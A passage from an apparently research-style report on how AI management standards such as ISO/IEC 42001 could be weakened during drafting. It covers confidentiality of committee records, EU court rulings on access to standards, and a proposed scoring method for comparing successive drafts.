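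The committee doesn't accept every proposal, however. In 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. The United States then proposed them for ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard for lightweight ciphers. Also in 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that ISO and IEC had already standardised.

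Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, opposed the proposal because they suspected that the NSA knew how to break the ciphers. Critics also said that the agency had explained too little about its design choices. The American side withdrew all but the strongest versions. That didn't satisfy the opponents, and the committee ended the project in April 2018.

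The opponents named in that report were American allies who disagreed with the United States about whether to trust the designer. This is the clearest example of countries resisting a technical proposal because of where it came from. The dispute first removed the weaker versions and then kept the whole proposal out of the standard, rather than producing a vaguer cipher. Later in 2018, another JTC 1 subcommittee, which deals with automatic identification, published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, so the decision also depended on who took part.

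The rejection suggests how rivalry could leave an AI standard without limits. If a country proposed a limit and the others distrusted it, the committee could drop the proposal, and readers of the published text would not know it had existed.

### Results

In the table, "rivals" means the United States and China. The predictions come from the argument that their rivalry with each other and with the EU countries makes standards generic.

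| Case | Could both rivals vote? | Prediction | Result | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | No | More demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly right: more fixed duties, but no clause devoted to error limits | Supports a law; applies only to providers |
| prEN 18228 | No | More demanding than ISO/IEC 23894 | Partly right: requirements replace guidance, but no acceptable risk levels | Supports a law; still a draft |
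| GB/T 45654 | No, China alone | Hard limits possible | Right, though many limits concern permitted speech | Serves as a test for registration; one government decides |
| ISO 14001 | Yes, but before their rivalry over standards | More demanding than a text written amid rivalry | Wrong: no performance levels | American and European companies faced different legal risks |
| EMAS | No | More demanding than ISO 14001 | Right on reporting and aims, but no common emission limit | EU governments adopted it as a regulation |
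| IEC 61508 | Yes | No hard limits | Wrong: four levels with target failure rates | Older; the targets suit hardware better than software |
| ISO/IEC 18033-3 | Yes | No exact requirements | Wrong: exact algorithms from rival states | Devices must work together; users choose from a list |
| Simon and Speck | Yes | A vaguer text | Wrong: removal of weaker versions, then rejection | Opponents included allies who distrusted the designer |

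## Which drafting records exist and who can read them

ISO's *Policy on communication of committee work to external parties and document retention* (2016) requires committees to keep all documents, minutes and resolutions on an online platform and forbids them to delete any. If a country had unsuccessfully asked SC 42 to limit wrongful rejections, the request would probably be in these files, though not in the published text of ISO/IEC 42001. The policy gives no date on which the files become public.

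### What each stage leaves behind

The table follows the current Directives. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 under earlier rules, so some details may have differed.

| Record | What it could reveal | Who receives it | What outsiders can get for SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal form and outline | Whether the proposer planned a limit | Committee members and liaison organisations | A few, through India |
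| Proposal ballot | Why countries voted no | The committee's secretariat and ISO or IEC staff, at least | India's own votes |
| Working drafts and working group minutes | Limits that experts dropped early | The working group | Normally nothing |
| Committee drafts | Changes from one round to the next | P-members and O-members | Normally nothing |
| Comments on committee drafts, with decisions | Who wanted a change and whether they got it | P-members and O-members | Normally nothing |
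| Enquiry draft | The text before its last major revision | All national bodies | A copy during public comment |
| Report on the enquiry vote | Votes, comments and the reply to each comment | All national bodies | A country's own vote, if it agrees |
| Final draft and redline | Late changes | All national bodies receive the draft | Both, from a bookseller |
| Comments on the final draft | Objections that came too late | ISO or IEC staff, who archive them | Nothing |
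| Plenary resolutions | Objections to projects and timetables | Committee members | Two meetings, through India |

The comment tables would be the best evidence of dilution. Suppose Germany had asked for a 5% limit in a committee draft and the committee had refused. One row would give the clause, Germany's wording and the decision, and nearby rows might show who had asked for the opposite. After the enquiry vote, ISO/IEC allow the secretariat 12 weeks to prepare a report with every comment and an observation on each. The report goes to all national bodies, including those outside SC 42. ISO alone had 162 members in 2016, so many organisations probably hold a copy of the report on ISO/IEC 42001.

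Proposal ballots could supply some of the reasons missing from the 2024 plenary resolutions, because a national body's vote against a new project now counts only if the body justifies it.

Working groups leave a much poorer record. An engineer can talk colleagues out of a limit before anyone writes it into a draft, and the conversation may not appear in the minutes. Sustained opposition should be easier to trace, because a party has to express it at a meeting where minutes are taken. Dilution is therefore hard to detect from the minutes, since they are more likely to include objectors who lost than those who got a limit dropped early.

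Meeting recordings won't supply the missing information. A convenor can record a meeting only if nobody objects, and any participant can have the recording switched off while they speak. The convenor must destroy the recording once the group has approved the minutes.

### Confidentiality and copyright

Under the 2016 policy, participants in ISO's work may not give outsiders working documents, minutes or the content of any draft. They may share committee resolutions, a project's current stage and whether a ballot passed, but not how another country voted. Questions about an expert's identity or employer have to go to the national body that appointed the expert, so anyone studying the influence of large companies would have to ask each national body separately.

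The Directives also keep journalists out of meetings and forbid participants from commenting publicly on what others said there. A researcher could join a national committee and read the drafts, but couldn't publish their contents.

ISO and IEC also own the copyright in every draft. The notice on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 forbids posting it on the internet or a company's intranet without written permission (ISO/IEC, 2023). Contributors keep the right to use their original text elsewhere. If a laboratory had offered SC 42 a test with a 5% limit, copyright wouldn't stop it from publishing its proposal, but the confidentiality policy might if the proposal had become a working document.

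This secrecy is not evidence that anyone weakened the text. ISO and its members sell standards, so they have a commercial reason to keep near-identical drafts off the internet. Delegates may also find it easier to change position in private.

The policy lets each national body disclose its own vote, so a researcher could write to all 49 P-members and ask how they voted on the two ballots for ISO/IEC 42001. Some would refuse, perhaps those whose votes would be most awkward to disclose. The researcher couldn't deduce the missing votes from the official result, because the policy lets ISO's participants say only whether a draft met the criteria. The policy covers ISO but not IEC, and the researcher wouldn't need to ask if IEC publishes votes by country on joint projects, though it is unclear whether it does.

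### What outsiders can get for SC 42

The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was the public's main chance to read the standard before it was final. BSI published its copy on 14 November 2022. Anyone with a free account could read it and comment until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub, a British website. Those comments went to BSI, which decides what the United Kingdom tells the committee. BSI withdrew the draft on 18 December 2023, the day the standard came out, so a researcher who didn't keep a copy may have trouble finding one.

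The working group and the committee had done most of their negotiating before the public saw the draft. If they removed a limit, they probably did so before November 2022.

The bookseller iTeh Standards offers the final draft and a redline, which marks insertions and deletions. Each is 51 pages long, and the opening pages are free to preview. ISO also publishes the dates when each project reached each stage, which can show that a project was delayed but not why.

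#### What India has posted

India's postings are much more informative. The agenda for its national committee's September 2024 meeting is on the Bureau of Indian Standards' public website, although the first line reads "For BIS Use Only". It lists India's votes in 21 SC 42 ballots, with 16 in favour, three against and two abstentions. India attached comments to six of these votes, but the list doesn't include the comments themselves. The Bureau has also posted proposal forms and the 2024 plenary resolutions.

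One of the Bureau's comment tables covers ISO/IEC 42001 itself. It dates from early 2024, when India was preparing to adopt the published text unchanged as a national standard. The comments therefore couldn't alter the text, but India could pass good ones on to SC 42 for a later edition.

One commenter wanted the definition of an impact assessment to cover effects on organisations as well as on individuals and societies, and the official who handled the comments agreed. The Bureau of Indian Standards recorded that India had made similar comments on ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on impact assessment, and that SC 42 had not agreed to them. Public records of rejected comments like this are rare. The refusal did not dilute the standard, because the change would have added the company's own interests to an assessment meant to protect other people. The table doesn't show which countries opposed the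 change or why.

Two other comments come closer to the question of limits. In one, the commenter complained that clause 6.1.2 doesn't explain the need to identify how much risk is tolerable. The official replied that the organisation must define this itself under its risk criteria. The commenter weakened the case by proposing wording already in the standard.

The other asked for risk treatment to include telling customers about an AI system's limitations and known risks, as happens with medicines. That duty would have been firmer than the standard's provision for sharing information "as appropriate". The official thought existing guidance was enough. A later version of the table from the Bureau of Indian Standards shows that on 1 July 2024 a working group decided only to check whether more guidance was needed.

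Neither suggestion had reached SC 42, so no rival country could have blocked either one. A stricter proposal can fail at the national level for ordinary reasons, and it would then not appear in an international comment table, which would contain only what national committees had chosen to send.

Most of the Indian postings date from 2024, but SC 42 drafted ISO/IEC 42001, its best-known standard, between 2020 and 2023. The postings therefore can't show what the committee removed from that standard, though they are good evidence of how it works.

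### More open committees

Other committees under JTC 1 publish more. SC 2, which standardises the characters computers use for the world's writing systems, posts its resolutions openly. At its June 2026 meeting in Paris, it approved the disposition of comments on a draft of its main standard, ISO/IEC 10646, and gave the number of the document that contains it (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2, 2026). The working group responsible has long posted such documents on a public website, so an outsider can follow a proposed character from first submission to final decision. The C++ working group, under another JTC 1 subcommittee, publishes its proposals and successive working drafts.

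ISO and IEC evidently tolerate more openness than the 2016 policy suggests. Both groups may publish so much because they serve large communities of programmers and scholars who contribute from outside the national bodies. SC 42 could probably do the same if its members wanted to.

The Internet Engineering Task Force goes further and publishes every version of every draft that its participants submit, along with its mailing lists and meeting minutes. Anyone can compare two versions and look up the argument that led to a change. Simcoe's study of delays in internet standards relied on these archives, and nobody outside SC 42 could do the same kind of study of its working groups.

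### The European cases on access

EU courts have been opening up published standards, but not drafts. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to documents that EU institutions hold. The Commission refused because of copyright and saw no overriding public interest in disclosure (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's General Court agreed.

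The Court of Justice reversed this on 5 March 2024. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and should be freely accessible. CEN and CENELEC (2024) stressed that the judgment left their copyright intact, although the court's adviser had proposed denying harmonised standards copyright protection. Fortuna (2024) still reported that the judgment could hurt a lucrative business for standards bodies.

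In September 2024 the Commission also decided to grant access to some ISO and IEC standards, and both organisations sued. *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out their arguments. They say that the earlier judgment covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission took their property without fair compensation and would give copies to anyone in the world, including people EU law doesn't bind. They also complain that the Commission never consulted them. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

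A separate case has since weakened part of their argument. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce the limits on cigarette emissions. According to IBF Solutions, the EU directive that sets those limits refers to ISO standards for the method of measurement. On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that people must have free access to international standards that a directive refers to in this way. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, adds that the EU would be responsible for the cost. That partly answers the complaint about compensation, but it doesn't settle whether the Commission may send copies to people the law doesn't affect.

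Among AI standards, the case for free access is strongest for EN 18286, because the Official Journal has listed it. The case is weaker for ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such legal role.

#### Whether the cases could reach drafts

The judgments are unlikely to give the public access to SC 42's drafts, because they rest on the idea that people should be able to read the rules that apply to them. A draft doesn't apply to anyone, and a clause that the committee deleted in 2021 has even less legal effect than the standard it published.

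Regulation 1049/2001 might offer a limited way to obtain committee drafts, because it covers documents an EU institution has received as well as those it has written. The Commission is a liaison member of SC 42 and may well hold some of the committee's drafts. It could refuse a request for them in order to protect ISO and IEC's commercial interests, and the applicant would then need a new argument for an overriding public interest. The best one might be that governments use these standards, so the public should know how they were made. No court has so far accepted that argument for drafts.

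The prospects for transparency are somewhat better for the European AI standards. The Commission requested these standards, and its officials follow the drafting. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how European bodies develop them. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency requirements among the changes in the Commission's proposed law on European standardisation. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on that law, which would govern the European system but not SC 42.

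## How to measure weakening from one draft to the next

Suppose a national body gave a researcher every draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and all the comment tables. Most changes between drafts would probably concern spelling, layout and word order, so the researcher would need a way to find the few that reduced what a company has to do. Counting how often "shall" appears wouldn't be enough, because a committee can remove a limit from a requirement without removing the word "shall".

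Comparing the drafts one obligation at a time works better. The researcher matches each obligation with its later version, scores how firmly each version binds the user, and looks for the comment that led to any change.

### Matching the provisions

The researcher should first split each draft into provisions that each contain one obligation. "The organization shall test the system and publish the results" contains two, and a committee might drop only the second. Clause numbers help match provisions across drafts, but committees renumber clauses and move text, so the researcher should also search by wording.

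A provision that seems to have disappeared may have moved to another document. If the committee moved a paragraph on impact assessment from ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO/IEC 42005, for example, the text would remain but would no longer be a requirement, because ISO/IEC 42005 contains only guidance. The researcher should score the provision in its new place.

A language model could propose most of the matches, and a person could decide the doubtful ones. The model would probably have to run on the researcher's own computer because of ISO's confidentiality policy.

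### A score for each provision

Four features determine how much a provision demands. The values below are a reasonable starting point, but another researcher might choose different ones.

| Factor | What the researcher looks for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, *v* | "Shall" | 1 |
| | "Should" | 0.5 |
| | Neither | 0 |
| Place, *p* | Text the user must follow | 1 |
| | Text the user must only consider, or can exclude with reasons | 0.5 |
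| | Informative text or a separate guidance document | 0 |
| Measurable criterion, *m* | A limit on the result | 3 |
| | A specified method, but no limit | 2 |
| | An activity only | 1 |
| Discretion, *d* | None | 1 |
| | Some, as when the user sets the limit or acts "as appropriate" | 0.5 |

The strength of a provision is

*S* = *v* × *p* × *m* × *d*

The factors are multiplied because a zero in one can cancel the others. For example, a "shall" in an informative annex binds nobody, however precise the sentence is. A compulsory 5% limit on a CV screener's wrongful rejections would get the maximum score of 3. The requirement in clause 6.1.1 that an organisation set its own risk criteria gets 0.5, because it makes the activity compulsory but leaves the content to the organisation.

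To compare two drafts, the researcher adds up the changes and divides by the earlier total:

change = Σ *w* (*S*later − *S*earlier) ÷ Σ *w* *S*earlier

The weight *w* reflects how much the provision matters to safety. A deleted provision scores 0 in the later draft, and a new provision scores 0 in the earlier one. A negative result means the text became weaker.

The following provisions and scores are invented, and every weight is 1.

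| Subject | Earlier draft | Score | Later draft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | Shall not exceed 5%, measured as in Annex X | 3 | Shall not exceed a limit the company sets, measured as in Annex X | 1 |
| Test sample | Shall follow the sampling method in Annex X | 2 | Should follow that method | 1 |
| Telling applicants | Shall tell rejected applicants that it used AI | 1 | Shall tell them as appropriate | 0.5 |
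| Records | Nothing | 0 | Shall keep test results | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | | 3.5 |

The later draft is weaker by 2.5 points out of 6, or 42%. Each draft has three sentences with "shall", so counting that verb would have shown no change.

The researcher should also report losses and gains separately. The committee removed 3.5 points and added one, so the draft lost 58% of its original strength and gained 17%. In a single net figure, several new record-keeping duties could mask the loss of an important limit. Weighting the provisions also helps. If the limit on wrongful rejections counts three times as much as each other provision, the net fall is 54%.

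These percentages look more exact than they are. Nobody knows whether "should" is worth half as much as "shall", and it may be worth less to a company that does only what an auditor checks. If the values for "should" and for discretion are both 0.25 instead of 0.5, the fall in the example is about 63%, and if both are 0.75, it is 21%. The draft becomes weaker under all three sets of values, but the researcher shouldn't put much trust in the size of the fall. If a reasonable change in the values turned a loss into a gain, the researcher would do better to report no clear result.

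A document that contains only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894, needs a different scale. Every sentence in it would score 0 for place, so the researcher would have to leave that factor out and compare the recommendations with one another.

### Signs beyond the individual sentence

A committee can weaken a standard by narrowing its scope, without changing any requirement. If a standard for all CV-screening systems were narrowed to those that work without human review, each sentence would keep its score, but far fewer employers would have to follow the standard. The researcher should compare scopes first and estimate how many systems the new draft no longer covers.

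The committee's own description of such a change isn't much help. In Seoul in April 2024, SC 42 changed the scopes of three projects on human oversight and language processing and called each change a "clarification" (the new scopes are in the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 resolutions). A clarification can add or remove content, and readers would need the old wording to tell which it did.

Titles can also reveal a change. The Indian proposal was called "Reliability of AI Systems" at Seoul, but by the time it went to a ballot it concerned only the assessment of reliability. That looks like a weakening, though the new title may only describe what the proposer had always intended.

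Changing a draft to a lower document type can affect every provision at once. If a draft International Standard becomes a Technical Report, its score drops to zero, but if it becomes a Technical Specification, its requirements can remain unchanged.

Deleted numbers are the easiest sign of weakening to search for. A program can list every number in a draft, except dates and clause numbers, and check which are missing from the next draft. A person then has to find out why each one is missing, because the committee may have corrected an error or moved the number to a table.

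Phrases such as "as appropriate", "where applicable" and "to the extent practicable" are harder to judge. They sometimes prevent an absurd result, such as a small shop having to publish the same reports as a bank. They can also be concessions made to reach agreement. Bres et al. (2011) followed the negotiation of ISO 26000, ISO's guidance standard on social responsibility, and found that keeping some ambiguity was important to the process. A vague phrase is more likely to be a concession if it first appears after a dispute than if it was in the first draft.

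#### The split of TS 22440

One change to SC 42's functional safety project can be read in two opposite ways. TS 22440 began as a single document with "Requirements" in its title. In Seoul, the committee split it into part 1 for requirements, part 2 for guidance and part 3 for examples. The three parts have almost identical scopes and cover the same uses of AI in safety functions.

This arrangement would make it easy to weaken a requirement. A drafter who disliked one could propose moving it to part 2 without having to argue that the subject was unimportant. The text would still exist, but a manufacturer could ignore it and still conform to part 1.

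The innocent explanation is at least as good. The resolution states that the scope hasn't changed from the original project. An ISO advice sheet recommends splitting standards into self-contained parts, because these are easier to develop and revise. IEC 61508, on which the series builds, also puts its requirements in some parts and its guidelines and examples in others.

Comparing the drafts could show whether splitting the single document weakened it. Suppose that document had 100 requirements of equal strength. If all 100 are in part 1 after the split, the committee has only reorganized the text. If part 1 has 70 and the other 30 are in part 2 with "should" in place of "shall", the series has lost 30% of its strength. The unanimous vote for the split doesn't show which happened, because members who wanted fewer requirements would have supported it too.

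### A trial on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001

Researchers can run a small trial of the method on the free pages of the marked copy of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Those pages end in clause 3, before the requirements begin, so the trial can show whether the method raises false alarms, but not whether the committee weakened clause 6.

Two changes look suspicious at first sight. In the Introduction, the earlier text said that specific issues related to AI "need to be considered" in the design of processes, and the new text says that they "should be considered". In the scope, the earlier text said that the standard helps in meeting "applicable regulatory requirements". The word "regulatory" is in the marked copy, which includes deleted words as well as new ones, but not in the clean copy that ISO/IEC put to the vote, so somebody removed it while preparing the ballot text. The published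 standard doesn't have it either.

| Place | Earlier wording | Later wording | Change in *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | AI issues "need to be considered" | "should be considered" | 0 |
| Introduction | "It is important that" the management system "is integrated" with the company's processes | It "should be integrated" | 0 |
| Scope | "applicable regulatory requirements" | "applicable requirements" | 0 |

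Neither version of the text in the first row required anything, because the Introduction is informative, but a researcher who scored verbs alone would count the verb change as a loss. ISO and IEC's drafting rules also explain the edit, since they don't allow requirements in an introduction and no longer list "needs to" as an equivalent of "shall". KANBrief (2015), a newsletter from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns that a careless choice of verb can create unintended room for interpretation. An editor who replaces "need to" with one of the defined verbs removes that kind of doubt.

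The same editing made the sentence in the second row slightly firmer by replacing "it is important that", which isn't one of the defined forms, with "should", which marks a recommendation. Someone who wanted to weaken the text is unlikely to have made both changes.

The missing "regulatory" is a little harder to explain. Under ISO's advice sheet, standards can't require compliance with the law and can make only informative references to it. The old sentence only described the standard's purpose, so the rule didn't strictly require the deletion. An editor may have applied the rule cautiously, or wanted the scope to match the AI policy in clause 5.2, which also refers to "applicable requirements". Companies lost no duty, because the new phrase is, if anything, broader and covers regulations as well as contracts and other requirements.

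Both changes are therefore false alarms. The same rule about the law could cause a much larger false alarm. If an early draft required companies to comply with discrimination law and ISO's editors removed the sentence, the score would drop sharply even though no country had asked for the change.

Simply measuring how much text changed would have been even more misleading, because the longest edits in the free pages are to a standard foreword paragraph about patents, which has nothing to do with AI. Other edits change "utilise" to "utilize".

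A catalogue description of the European adoption of the ISO/IEC standard was also useful in the trial. It still includes "regulatory", and in it the document "helps" an organisation "develop or use" AI systems. In the final text, the document is "intended to help" an organisation "develop, provide or use" them, and the addition of "provide" widens the scope. The marked copy doesn't show the changes to these two phrases, so the description probably preserves a sentence from a still earlier draft.

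The score misses some changes. In clause 3, the final draft took its terms from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, but the published version leaves out the year. An undated reference normally means the latest edition, so a new definition in one standard could change a duty in another without a vote on the second. The omission probably makes no difference here, because clause 2 still gives the year. Researchers should still check references and definitions separately, because a narrower definition of "AI system" would weaken every sentence that uses the term.

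### Linking a change to a comment

Once the researcher has found a real loss, the comment table may show where it came from. If the new text matches the wording of an accepted comment, the link to that comment is strong. If several countries asked for the same change, the researcher should split the attribution equally among them. Some changes will match no comment, perhaps because experts agreed on them in a meeting, and the researcher should leave those unattributed.

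The researcher also has to judge how each comment would have changed the text. The commenter's own label and explanation can be misleading, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' table of 44 comments on ISO/IEC 42001 shows. Those comments came too late to change the text, but they are useful for training coders.

One commenter called "document" an "extra word" and wanted to delete it from clause 4.4, which requires the organisation to establish, maintain, improve "and document" its management system. Deleting it would have removed a duty from the clause, though other clauses also require records. The official who replied kept the text, apparently because they thought the comment was about the phrase "this document". A coder who relied on the commenter's explanation would have classified this request as tidying up.

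Another comment would have removed "societies" from the advice on assessing an AI system's effects, without mentioning the deletion. The official noticed and asked for a reason. A deletion can also strengthen a text. A proposal to delete "material" from a control on "material enhancements" would have made the organisation document requirements for every enhancement, and the official agreed with it. Coders therefore need to read the full sentence before and after each deletion.

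The labels commenters give their proposed changes are also unreliable. One commenter proposed requiring top management to promote risk-based thinking, which would have been a new duty, but marked the change as "editorial".

Coders should also record the reason for each decision. One commenter asked SC 42 to make several standards, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, normative references in ISO/IEC 42001 so that they would become part of its requirements. The official refused because ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards don't do this. Many such replies in SC 42's own tables would support the view that SC 42 was copying a familiar format. Replies that nobody knew how to test a property would support the explanation based on measurement.

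### Earlier studies of comments

Researchers have already coded drafting records on a large scale, though on other subjects. The closest case within ISO is ISO 26000, whose working group made its comments public. In *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, Balzarova and Castka (2012) checked whether each of the 2,052 comments on one working draft had influenced the next draft. They scored a comment 1 if the drafters accepted it, −1 if they rejected it, and 0 if they accepted part of it or it proposed no change. Both researchers coded the same random fifth of the comments and had a high agreement score of 0.89.

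The table gives the shares of accepted and rejected comments, calculated from their counts. The remaining comments scored 0.

| Source | Comments | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 683 | 27% | 19% |
| Government | 201 | 23% | 19% |
| Consumers | 250 | 30% | 24% |
| Labour | 89 | 28% | 18% |
| NGOs | 264 | 25% | 14% |
| Service, support, research and others | 236 | 29% | 20% |
| Joint comments and national committees | 429 | 22% | 22% |

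No group was much more successful than the others at getting its comments accepted, but Balzarova and Castka conclude that industry was the most influential because it sent the most comments. Industry supplied a quarter of the participants and about a third of the accepted comments.

Their summary measure is harder to interpret than the plain accepted and rejected shares, and it makes the groups look more alike than they were. For a group with more acceptances than rejections, it equals the accepted share multiplied by the difference between the two shares. That difference was 10 percentage points for NGOs and about 4 for government, but multiplying by accepted shares of roughly a quarter reduces these to 0.03 and 0.01.

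A more serious limitation is that every comment counts equally. A group could get 50 wording corrections accepted, lose its one request for a minimum requirement, and appear very successful. The researchers' reading of the comments suggests that this matters. The drafters mostly rejected requests for certification, which often came from consumer representatives, and requests to define minimum requirements. Both kinds of request would have changed a format that the participants had already agreed on. But industry didn't always get its way either. NGOs got organisational governance included in the standard, even though industry wanted to keep it out.

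*A Comparison of Stakeholder Engagement Practices in Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (van der Ven, 2023) comes closer to measuring dilution, because van der Ven coded what a comment was meant to do as well as who sent it. The study covers 7,945 public consultation comments across six schemes for sustainable products. Comments meant to weaken or clarify a standard were significantly more likely to succeed than others, and who sent them made little difference. Many of the successful ones concerned criteria that people considered too expensive or time-consuming.

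This result should make anyone cautious about blaming rivalry. If SC 42 accepted most American requests for weaker text, that could mean committees tend to accept such requests from everyone. However, the sustainability schemes don't vote by country. A request to clarify a sentence may also be harmless, so researchers would need to separate requests for clarification from requests for weaker text before applying the finding to ISO and IEC.

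Helms, Oliver and Webb also studied the ISO 26000 negotiations in *Antecedents of Settlement on a New Institutional Practice* (2012), asking what leads organisations with different interests to settle on a common practice. That question is separate from whether the text became weaker, since organisations can settle on a strict standard or a mild one.

### Separating rivalry from other causes

To test whether rivalry has an effect, a researcher can compare how often requests for weaker text succeed across two groups of countries and two kinds of clause, sensitive and neutral. Sensitive clauses cover matters on which the United States, China and the EU countries are likely to disagree, such as error limits or disclosure to governments. Neutral clauses cover matters such as staff training or the format of records.

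Here are some invented results for 160 requests to weaken a clause:

| Who asked | Success on sensitive clauses | Success on neutral clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Other states | 16 of 40 (40%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The rivals do 20 points better on sensitive clauses but also 5 points better on neutral ones, perhaps because they send more experienced delegates. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 15 points. Researchers used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study workplace injuries.

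The 15 points could easily be chance, because with so few requests the 95% margin of error is about 31 points either way. To reduce it to 10 points, the researcher would need roughly 375 requests in each cell, or 1,500 altogether. A single draft of ISO 26000 attracted over 2,000 comments of all kinds, so a study of SC 42 would probably have to combine several standards.

Coders shouldn't know who made a request when they decide whether it would weaken the text. Someone who expects China to resist transparency might otherwise see resistance in a harmless Chinese comment. Before coding begins, an assistant should hide the country column and remove clues from the comments themselves, such as a mention of the American four-fifths rule, which gives away the likely source. Different people should decide which clauses are sensitive, before anyone calculates the results.

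Even a large and reliable difference would show only that powerful states get their way more often, not that rivalry is the reason. To test whether countries resist a proposal because of who made it, the researcher can compare how they respond to requests for stricter text from different countries. Suppose the United States opposes 12 of 20 such requests from China but only 6 of 20 similar requests from Japan and Korea. If coders who didn't know the source had judged the two sets equally demanding, the difference would suggest that the origin of a proposal mattered. If the United States opposed 12 in each set, it would seem to dislike strict requirements whoever proposes them. The researcher should also check how China responds to American requests.

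Expertise could distort either comparison. In the ISO 26000 study, consumer representatives had more success in the clause on consumer issues than elsewhere, and labour representatives had influence on labour issues. A country whose experts know most about a subject may win arguments about it on merit. The researcher could partly allow for this by comparing requests within the same clause.

If a company influenced several national committees, their comments might contain the same unusual sentences, which a text search could find quickly. But allied committees sometimes copy from one another, so the researcher would also need to know who sat on each one.

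### Weakening before the first draft

The method can measure only what disappears from a draft. If the drafters leave an error limit out of the first draft to avoid objections, the measured change will be zero.

A comparison of the drafts of ISO 26000 would miss the most important concession, which ISO made before drafting began. Between 2002 and 2004, before the working group existed, an ISO advisory group found that the interested parties disagreed about certification, so ISO decided to produce a guidance standard that nobody could certify against. The first working draft and the final standard were both guidance, so comparing them would not reveal this concession.

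Proposal forms let the researcher start the comparison at an earlier stage. The Seoul resolutions give the document numbers of several forms and draft outlines, so a researcher could ask a national body for a particular file. Documents N 1780 and N 1781, for example, are the form and outline for a project on how to express the uncertainty of an AI system's results. Its proposed title begins "Guidance and requirements". If the published title had only "Guidance", the researcher would know that the requirements had disappeared after the proposal.

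The proposers may already have made their text milder to get it through the ballot, and finding out requires interviewing them. The interviewer should first ask an open question, such as what they considered including but left out, and why. Asking straight away whether China objected would invite people to repeat a familiar explanation. It also helps to interview several people separately and ask for notes or emails from the time, because memories change once a standard has succeeded or failed.

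Insiders can explain choices that a comment table only records. Atler (2011), in *The Impact of the United Nations Secretary-General's Special Representative*, gives a drafting-team member's account of how the human rights text of ISO 26000 developed. Such accounts are biased, because people tend to remember their own contributions as more important, and their opponents' motives as worse, than they were. An interviewer would need to hear from those who resisted a provision as well as those who wanted it.

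A national body could make weakening much easier to study by including optional safety grades in its first proposal for a future standard. If the committee then removed them, the drafts would show when, and the comments might show who asked for the removal.
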